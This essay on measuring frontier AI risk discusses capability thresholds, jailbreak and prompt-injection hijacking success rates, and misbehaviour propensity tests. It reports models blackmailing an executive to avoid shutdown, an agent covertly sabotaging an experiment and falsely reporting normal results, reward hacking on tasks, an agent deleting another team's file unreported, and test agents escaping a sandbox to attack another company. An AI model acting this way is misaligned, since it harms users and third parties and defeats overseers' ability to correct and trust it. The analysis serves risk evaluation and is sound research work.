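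In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a way to make the guess explicit. Developers would first decide how much risk is acceptable, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, and use that to help set capability thresholds. They would base most decisions on these thresholds because risk estimates are still too unreliable. If the estimates improve, developers could use them more directly in decisions.

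This seems the best defence of capability thresholds, since it treats capability as a stand-in and requires developers to state what it stands in for. Few have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers on how clearly they define the risk they will accept, and all twelve got less than 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is too high, or whether a developer that raises it has learned something or become more willing to take risks.

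Before a model's release, the easiest evidence to gather is the furthest from real attacks. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, whereas the laboratory trial took eight weeks and its results appeared about six months after the last session. Two new models came out during the trial. OpenAI relies first on automated evaluations, partly because it releases models so often, and reserves expert testing and laboratory studies for cases that need a closer look. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the first decision usually depends on a proxy for uplift, and uplift is only one input to likelihood.

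The premises support using a capability threshold as a tripwire. When a model crosses it, the developer can no longer assume that the added risk is negligible and has to find out more or add protection. The premises do not show that harm is likely above the threshold, but they do support acting on a "cannot rule out" result, because a missed capability could lead to serious harm and the developer can relax the safeguards later.

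### Added risk, compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what an attacker could already do with alternatives such as an older model, a search engine or a textbook. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of models that anyone can download, and found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

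This approach comes much closer to measuring likelihood than a capability score does, because it includes the defences and the starting level of risk. A model that explains something already in textbooks could score well on a capability test without adding to the risk.

The result depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widespread. Hong and colleagues used the internet of 2025 with AI tools blocked. Other developers compare a new model with a rival's. If each of ten successive models makes success 10% more likely than the last, none of them adds much over its predecessor, but together they multiply the chance of success by about 2.6.

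*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. Beam's developer used the results as one input in judging the marginal risk of release. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant and one participant was a marked outlier, but the developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison cannot establish that by itself, because two models that both helped a great deal could also produce about equal results. Because the trial was so small, its failure to find a difference is also only weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3.

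OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for marginal risk: if a competitor releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions reduce the danger of a race but do not remove it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry, since each company can truthfully report that it has added little risk.

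### When a developer can no longer show inability

In some areas, developers can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an uplift of 2.53 times in Anthropic's 2025 biology trial of Claude Opus 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections, as Zhang and colleagues note. Such trials have typically had only eight to ten participants, so the figure is a reason for caution but a poor basis for calculation.

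OpenAI reached this point in cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had Critical capability. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI acted because it was no longer confident that Astra lacked this capability, though it had not shown that Astra had it.

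OpenAI tightened security, paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The two reasons were Astra and a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

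A capability threshold can be hard to apply even when everyone agrees that capability is the right thing to measure. OpenAI had committed in 2025 to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It stopped the work that fell short of the new controls but let some other work continue. Whether this kept the commitment depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new controls were the safeguards the commitment required.

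On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections. Over those four weeks, the evidence of dangerous capability became stronger, while OpenAI moved from pausing work to releasing the model. This makes sense if OpenAI judged that its safeguards would keep most attackers from using the capability, but not if capability measured the likelihood of harm. A judgment about safeguards is a claim about resistance, and it needs different evidence from a claim about capability.

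## Success rates of attacks on AI models

Whether a highly capable model is safe to release depends largely on its safeguards. Testers usually evaluate these by attacking them, then report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test.

In some tests, the tester plays a user who tries to jailbreak the model into giving a forbidden answer, such as help with a crime. In others, the tester plays an outsider who attacks the user by planting instructions (prompt injection) meant to hijack the user's agent, a model that uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. The tester then checks whether the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's.

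Both kinds of test look for a weakness in the model itself, so they are closer to a search for software flaws than capability evaluations are. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, explains the weakness behind hijacking. An agent generally receives its developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input, so a malicious email can pass for an instruction. This weakness is a vulnerability as ISO and NIST define the term.

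A flaw in a program usually gives the same result every time, but a model can refuse a request and then comply when it is repeated. Testers therefore need to measure how often an attack succeeds. This rate is a susceptibility in FAIR's sense.

### What the percentage depends on

An attack success rate of 40% means little without a description of the attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what a full definition needs:

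- the conditions, including who attacks, what they know and what access and resources they have
- the goals, meaning the forbidden requests or malicious tasks that the attackers pursue
- the criteria for success, and the judge (a person or a program) who applies them
- the counting rule, such as whether an attacker gets one try at each goal or succeeds if any of several tries works.

Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both tests measure it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Medical researchers would reject this comparison, but similar ones are common in tests of AI models.

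An attack's success rate can depend more on the attacker than on the model. CAISI tested agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the test's tasks and tried them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

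The way answers are judged can affect the success rate even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small models that anyone can download. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% when a program counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The rate fell to 2.7% when a language model also judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Many answers contained no refusal only because the model had restated the request instead of answering it.

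The number of tries also changes the result. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, then after *K* tries:

**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ**

An attack that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and an 87% chance in 100. A developer could therefore report 2% and a critic 87% for the same model.

The formula can be badly wrong when some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests in a test succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average for a single try is still 2%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded with only about 49% of the requests. Similarly, when CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one try and 80% after 25. If every try had had a 57% chance, 25 tries would almost always have been enough, so some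 of the attacks must have failed nearly every time.

Repeating a request can also reveal a weakness that a single try misses. Nguyen and colleagues sent one model 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and it refused them all. When they sent each request 100 times, the program that looked for refusals counted at least one success for all 50, and the stricter judge counted at least one for 25.

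### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's official announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulated environment, agents that followed these instructions ran malware, gave away login details and sent phishing emails.

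In a separate test with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. This ratio is also about 12, apparently by coincidence.

The announcement gives the ratio for hijacking but not the rates behind it. Press accounts give some rates for DeepSeek's other two models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models, a ratio of about nine. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model produced none, so there is no meaningful ratio.

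The ratio between two attack success rates is unstable when the lower rate is small. If attackers hijack one agent 24 times in 100 and another 2 times in 100, the ratio is 12. One more success against the second agent would lower the ratio to 8.

CAISI made all the attacks itself, so 12 is a ratio of two susceptibilities. To compare the number of real hijackings, an analyst would also need to know how often attackers target each kind of agent. Suppose attacks succeed 36% of the time against DeepSeek agents and 3% of the time against US agents:

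| Attacks a year on DeepSeek agents | Attacks a year on US agents | Hijackings of DeepSeek agents | Hijackings of US agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 360 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 360 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 360 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 30 |

The number of hijackings differs by a factor of 12 only in the first row, where attacks on US and DeepSeek agents are equally common. Attackers might concentrate on US agents if more companies trusted those agents with valuable accounts, as in the second and third rows. Attackers might instead prefer DeepSeek agents because these are easier to hijack, as in the last row, where the number of hijackings differs by a factor of 36.

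A company choosing a model for an agent that reads its email would probably receive about as many attacks with either model, because people who send malicious emails to thousands of companies seldom know which model will read them. If the attacks resemble CAISI's, the company could reasonably expect about 12 times as many hijackings with R1-0528. The evaluation is therefore useful to this company, even though nobody has counted the attacks. It is less useful if attackers find out which model the company uses and tailor their attacks to it.

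Someone who wants to jailbreak a model for forbidden help can choose the one that refuses least. The number of successful jailbreaks could therefore differ between the two groups of models by far more than 94% and 8% suggest. But the difference in total harm could be smaller, because some of these people would otherwise have kept trying with another model until they succeeded.

### How the finding changed in the retelling

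NIST's wording is mostly careful. Its announcement describes the DeepSeek models as "far more susceptible" to attack, which is what CAISI measured, and adds that their shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. But it also quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which CAISI's attack tests alone cannot establish.

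Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes the finding almost word for word, but its opening sentence drops the "may" and describes the models as posing risks to national security. GovConExec's *NIST Review* reports that DeepSeek agents were "12 times more likely than U.S. systems to be hijacked". NIST's wording refers to agents following malicious instructions, which implies that an attack has already happened, because someone must have planted those instructions. GovConExec's wording does not imply this, and a reader could easily take it as a forecast of incidents. Ticong's headline, "Easier to Hack", is shorter and more accurate because it describes how vulnerable the models are rather than how often they will be hacked.

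MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, applied the figure to DeepSeek's "most current" model, although CAISI reported it for R1-0528 and V3.1 was newer. MeriTalk did repeat CAISI's warning that the measurements have known methodological limitations. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, conflated the two kinds of attack. It gave stealing passwords and running malware as examples of the models complying with "overtly malicious user queries", but those results came from the hijacking tests, in which the user had asked for something harmless.

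The clearest example of the mistake predates CAISI's evaluation. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites earlier research as showing that DeepSeek is "11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals" than other models. That is a claim about what criminals do, and a test of a model's responses could not support it, however well designed. The article also cites better evidence of actual misuse from the security company Check Point, which confirmed that criminals were using DeepSeek to write password-stealing malware. This shows that misuse happens, but not that it is 11 times as common as with other models.

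Some critics rejected the whole evaluation, including Hartford, whose *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls it a "political hit piece". Hartford has a stake in the argument because he makes models with few or no refusals. He is right that a successful jailbreak does not make a model malicious, and that CAISI's private tests are hard for outsiders to check. He also complains that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. This is only partly fair, since CAISI did test gpt-oss, which anyone can download, but a wider comparison would have helped show whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek. Hartford also advises developers to test any model for jailbreaks and add their own safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing CAISI's results.

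### GLM-5.2 in 2026

A newer evaluation shows that not all Chinese models have weak resistance to hijacking. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. CAISI collected 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and tested them with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another, as an attacker who practises first might do. The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2.

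None of the 31 known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but other attacks might. CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model, and recorded how the best success rate changed as the system tried more candidates. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attacks than the other downloadable models, but fewer than the closed US models. This comparison covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" against hijacking than other downloadable models is appropriately modest.

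GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might have gained little. But when CAISI asked the model to develop working exploits for known software flaws, without an openly malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks.

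These results also understate how easily someone could misuse the model. People who download GLM-5.2 can alter it to remove its refusals, and prompt-based tests don't measure that risk. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound.

### If an attack is almost certain

A defender of attack success rates might reply that the number of attacks hardly matters for a widely used model. With millions of users, someone is bound to attack it, so whether any attack succeeds depends almost entirely on how susceptible the model is. NIST's guide to risk assessment allows organisations to make this kind of assumption about skilled attackers, provided they state it.

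CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and found at least one successful attack against each. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, so attackers may be able to reuse them instead of developing new attacks for each model.

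The contest organisers invited the attacks, so the number of attempts is not evidence of how often criminals try. But someone very likely does attack a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and the reply is right that some attack on such a model will almost certainly succeed.

However, this makes the attack success rate less informative about whether an attack will succeed, not more. With the same rates of 3% and 36% as before, and assuming that attacks are independent:

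| Number of attacks | Chance of at least one success at 3% | Chance of at least one success at 36% | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 36% | 0.03 and 0.36 |
| 10 | 26% | 99% | 0.3 and 3.6 |
| 100 | 95% | almost 100% | 3 and 36 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 30 and 360 |

After 1,000 attacks, both models have almost certainly failed at least once, and the twelvefold difference in susceptibility affects only how often they fail. A defender who knows only that some attack is certain can't tell which row applies. A company whose agent faces ten attacks a year has good reason to prefer the less susceptible model, because with it the company has a fair chance of avoiding a hijacking that year.

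The reply is strongest when one success causes most of the harm. If an agent holds a single valuable secret, the first hijacking may reveal it, and later ones add little. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, other people can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. In these cases, the chance of at least one success is the right quantity to estimate. The reply is weaker for harms that few people attempt. Even if millions of people try to get a chatbot to write something rude, it is not certain that anyone will use it to plan a biological attack.

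Susceptibility also doesn't measure how harmful each successful attack would be. The five tasks in CAISI's earlier test ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate of 57% weighted all five equally. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because the data theft succeeded much less often than some other tasks but would do far more damage than a harmless email.

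The consequences also depend on what the agent has permission to do. Suppose two companies' agents face the same number of attacks each year. Attackers hijack the first company's scheduling agent 360 times a year, and each hijacking costs $10 to fix. They hijack the second company's payments agent only 30 times a year, but each hijacking costs $5,000. The first company loses $3,600 a year and the second loses $150,000, although attacks on the second company's agent succeed one-twelfth as often.

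## Misbehaviour rates in tests and in use

An attack success rate describes how a model responds when someone attacks it. But a model can also do harm without an attacker, for example by cheating on a task or deceiving the person it works for. Behaviour tests measure its propensity to do such things in given circumstances.

Suppose the owner of the city house hires a house-sitter. He can read her letters, which is a capability. If she leaves a private letter open on the desk, there is a one-in-five chance that he reads it, which is a propensity. To predict how many letters he will read this year, she also has to know how often she leaves one open, which she can't learn by studying him.

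The 2026 Singapore priorities describe propensities as "how often and why" AI systems use certain capabilities, and call it "also useful" to assess them when judging how likely harm is. But "how often" could mean per opportunity or per year, and a test can measure only the first.

FAIR's factors help to keep the two apart. When the model itself is the source of the threat, its propensity corresponds to FAIR's probability of action, the chance that contact leads to an attempt:

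**Expected harmful events = uses × share of uses in which the circumstances arise × propensity × share of attempts that cause harm**

A behaviour test measures only a model's propensity to misbehave. The share of attempts that cause harm depends on the model's capability and on whether people or other safeguards stop the model in time.

### The blackmail experiment

The best-known test of propensity is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model played an assistant called Alex, with instructions to serve American industrial interests. The model learned from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut Alex down at five o'clock that afternoon, and that Johnson was having an affair. Many models wrote to Johnson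 threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

These are the rates for five of the models, from 100 runs each:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The 96% is a percentage of the runs of one scenario with one set of instructions, not of conversations, of companies that use the model, or even of occasions on which someone plans to replace it. The researchers deliberately left the model few options besides accepting failure or doing harm, and they acknowledged that placing so many important facts side by side might have made the blackmail more likely. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models did not resort to blackmail, which is useful evidence about what triggers the behaviour.

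In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, which would mean that tests understate the danger, but the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, and the runs may have differed in other ways. Even the higher rate is far below 96%, so the extra instruction apparently changed the model's behaviour a good deal.

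Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments, but news headlines gave the number without that statement. VentureBeat reported an "up to 96% blackmail rate against executives", which reads as though the executives were real. Fortune did better by adding that the rate applied when the models' "goals or existence is threatened", which is part of the condition, but a reader still could not tell that the threat was fictional.

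A milder form of coercion has since happened outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the blackmail study, describes how a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to press him to change his mind. This incident proves that an agent can behave this way in use, which the experiment could not. But it does not provide a rate, because nobody knows how many agents have had a contribution rejected and not retaliated.

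### Can an invented scenario be informative?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were testing. One of them, Herbert Terrace, studied films of his chimpanzee Nim and concluded that the teachers had unintentionally prompted much of Nim's signing. Summerfield and colleagues warned that AI researchers risked similar mistakes.

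The comparison fits the blackmail scenario fairly well. A story with a secret, a threat and a deadline almost suggests its own ending, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may supply it. Anthropic's control runs answer part of this objection by showing that the secret alone was not enough to produce blackmail, but they leave open whether the model was protecting itself or completing a familiar plot.

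A model might threaten an executive to protect itself or because it is imitating a thriller. An executive who receives a real threat is no better off in the second case, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting when a model will misbehave. A model that protects itself might do so in many circumstances, including ones unlike the test, whereas a model that completes plots would need circumstances that resemble a plot.

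Researchers who construct such scenarios can reply that they have no other way to study rare circumstances. If a situation arises once in ten million uses, they would have to watch about 30 million uses to see it three times, and serious harm might already have occurred by then. Lynch and colleagues describe their own cases as early warning signs. Once someone has found an example of an agent hiding a change to a program, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

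This reply is convincing as a defence of the experiments. Fire engineers burn furnished rooms to learn how fast a fire spreads, and the results are useful even though most rooms never catch fire. But engineers don't use those tests to estimate how many houses will catch fire next year. That estimate has to come from other evidence, and the equivalent estimate for AI misbehaviour is usually missing.

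The way researchers find a scenario also affects the rate. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures, adjusted their scenarios against particular models and kept the most striking results. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it did so secretly. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally.

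Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly. But each had only 20 runs, and a model that secretly interferes 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not doing so in any of them. The researchers developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they caution that another model's low rate may mean only that they did not find the version of the scenario that would trigger the behaviour.

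The rate also depends on what counts as misbehaviour. In 13 of its 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but it told the team each time. Its rate is therefore 0% for covert sabotage and 65% for any unauthorised interference.

### How often agents cheat

Few office assistants will ever discover an affair by an executive who is about to shut them down, but almost every agent is given tasks on which it could cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This behaviour, known as reward hacking, means satisfying whatever scores the work without doing the work properly. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

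Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates for the 20 models differ enormously:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
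| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal writes "0.8% of scenarios", but there were only 25 scenarios, and 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of one. The error is small, but it misleads readers because "0.8% of scenarios" sounds like the result of a survey of the situations that agents meet.

When two models' rates are far apart, the rates probably predict which model will cheat more on similar tasks. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to plausibly be chance. Small differences are less reliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or to Gemini 4 Neon's.

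It is much harder to predict how often a model will cheat for a particular user. An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has an average cheating rate of 4%, and so does an agent that cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario would find the first agent useless, while most other companies would never see it cheat. Gray Swan publishes separate results for each environment, and a buyer should look at the ones most like the intended work.

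Other tests show that the rate depends strongly on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks.

Other agents' behaviour can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent could see a record of its teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated, compared with 94% when the record included a cheat that had passed. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A rate measured on agents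 working alone could therefore be far too low for agents working in teams.

Counts of cheating also miss some cases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and describes the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may have overlooked some instances. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its software flagged in past evaluations, but it still describes its figures as a record of detections, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

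### From small cheats to serious harm

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states the main reason for caring about such tests in its headline. Some evidence supports the claim. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test.

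The Hugging Face attack shows that cheating on a test can do harm outside the test, but it gives no way to calculate the likelihood of such harm from a model's cheating rate. Nobody can say, for example, that a model with a 4% cheating rate on ordinary tasks is five times as likely to attack another company as one with a 0.8% rate.

The harm could also increase while the rate stays the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work. In the formula, the propensity would stay constant while the share of attempts that cause harm and the severity both rose.

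### From a test rate to an expected count

Suppose people use a model 100 million times. The propensities below come from the tests, but the shares of uses are invented:

| Circumstances | Share of uses | Propensity | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret, a threat of shutdown and a way to blackmail | 1 in 10 million | 96% | 9.6 |
| A tempting way to cheat, with a model like Astra | 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 8,000 |
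| A tempting way to cheat, with a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 in 100 | 62.8% | 628,000 |

The behaviour with the high percentage produces by far the fewest attempts because its circumstances are rare. If those circumstances arose once in 10,000 uses, it would produce 9,600 attempts. The estimate is only as accurate as the column of invented figures, and developers rarely publish data that could replace them.

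A test with no failures is even easier to misread. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. A higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound.

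At the upper bound of 0.3%, 100 million uses would produce 300,000 failures, but the true number could be much lower. If the true rate is one in a million, there will be about 100 failures, and a test of 1,000 trials would find no failures 99.9% of the time. The test cannot distinguish a model with that rate from one that fails 0.3% of the time, which is 3,000 times as often. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

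OpenAI simulated 54,000 coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Even if a test that large found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 18,000, which allows roughly 5,500 failures in 100 million uses.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that failures are independent, and both assumptions are often false. Testers usually choose difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower, but they may also leave out the circumstances that cause failures. Vaid's agents copied one another, so a thousand failure-free trials with isolated agents would be little evidence of how a thousand agents that share their work would behave.

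Reports from users have the opposite gap, because they give the number of failures but not the number of uses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. That is 3.4% of the reports, not of uses, and the reports are unverified. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance. The collection is good evidence that many kinds of misbehaviour happen in use, and it could suggest scenarios for testers. But nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many tasks went well.

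### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers can narrow the gap between tests and use without running millions of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how a model will behave across far more queries than were tested. The method starts from the observation that each query has its own probability of producing a harmful response. For most queries that probability is tiny, and in a large deployment the few queries with the highest probabilities produce most of the harmful responses.

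A larger sample is likely to contain a worse query, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern as the sample grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-ten-million chance of a harmful answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. Continuing the pattern gives a chance of about one in 1,000 for the worst of a million queries. The actual method fits a curve from the statistics of extreme events, which engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

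The method avoids the zero-failure problem by using more information than a count of failures. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once. But researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, in deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test.

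The forecast assumes that later queries will be of the same kind as the tested ones. If new users make different kinds of requests, the curve no longer applies.

*Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) uses real conversations instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI removed identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply, had a new model write a replacement, and counted the bad replies. Because the conversations come from actual use, each circumstance appears in the test about as often as it does in use. The resulting rate therefore already accounts for that frequency, which evaluators have to guess for an invented scenario.

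Replaying conversations can also uncover behaviour that researchers who design scenarios around blackmail and sabotage would be unlikely to think of testing. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information.

This approach is weaker for rare behaviour. If OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 0.003%, or 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. Jones's forecasts could in principle extend such a result, since real conversations are the kind of sample they require. Developers also cannot learn from old conversations what people will ask of a more capable model. To test an agent that sends emails or edits files, the developer has to simulate an environment that responds to its actions.

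OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists deployment simulation and monitoring of real use inside the company among its methods. Using both is sensible because the company can check its simulations against the outcomes it observes through monitoring.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, compares the share of safe decisions each of six models made in tests with the share in comparable real use. The tasks were long ones in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made a smaller share of safe decisions in the tests. For these models and tasks, applying the test rate directly to real use would therefore have overestimated the misbehaviour.

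### When the model recognises the test

Hsu and Arnesen found that a model's behaviour depended on what it believed a test was for. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. These results count against the usual worry that a model will behave well when it recognises a test and badly when it doesn't, although the 6.5% and 55.1% in the blackmail experiment fit that pattern.

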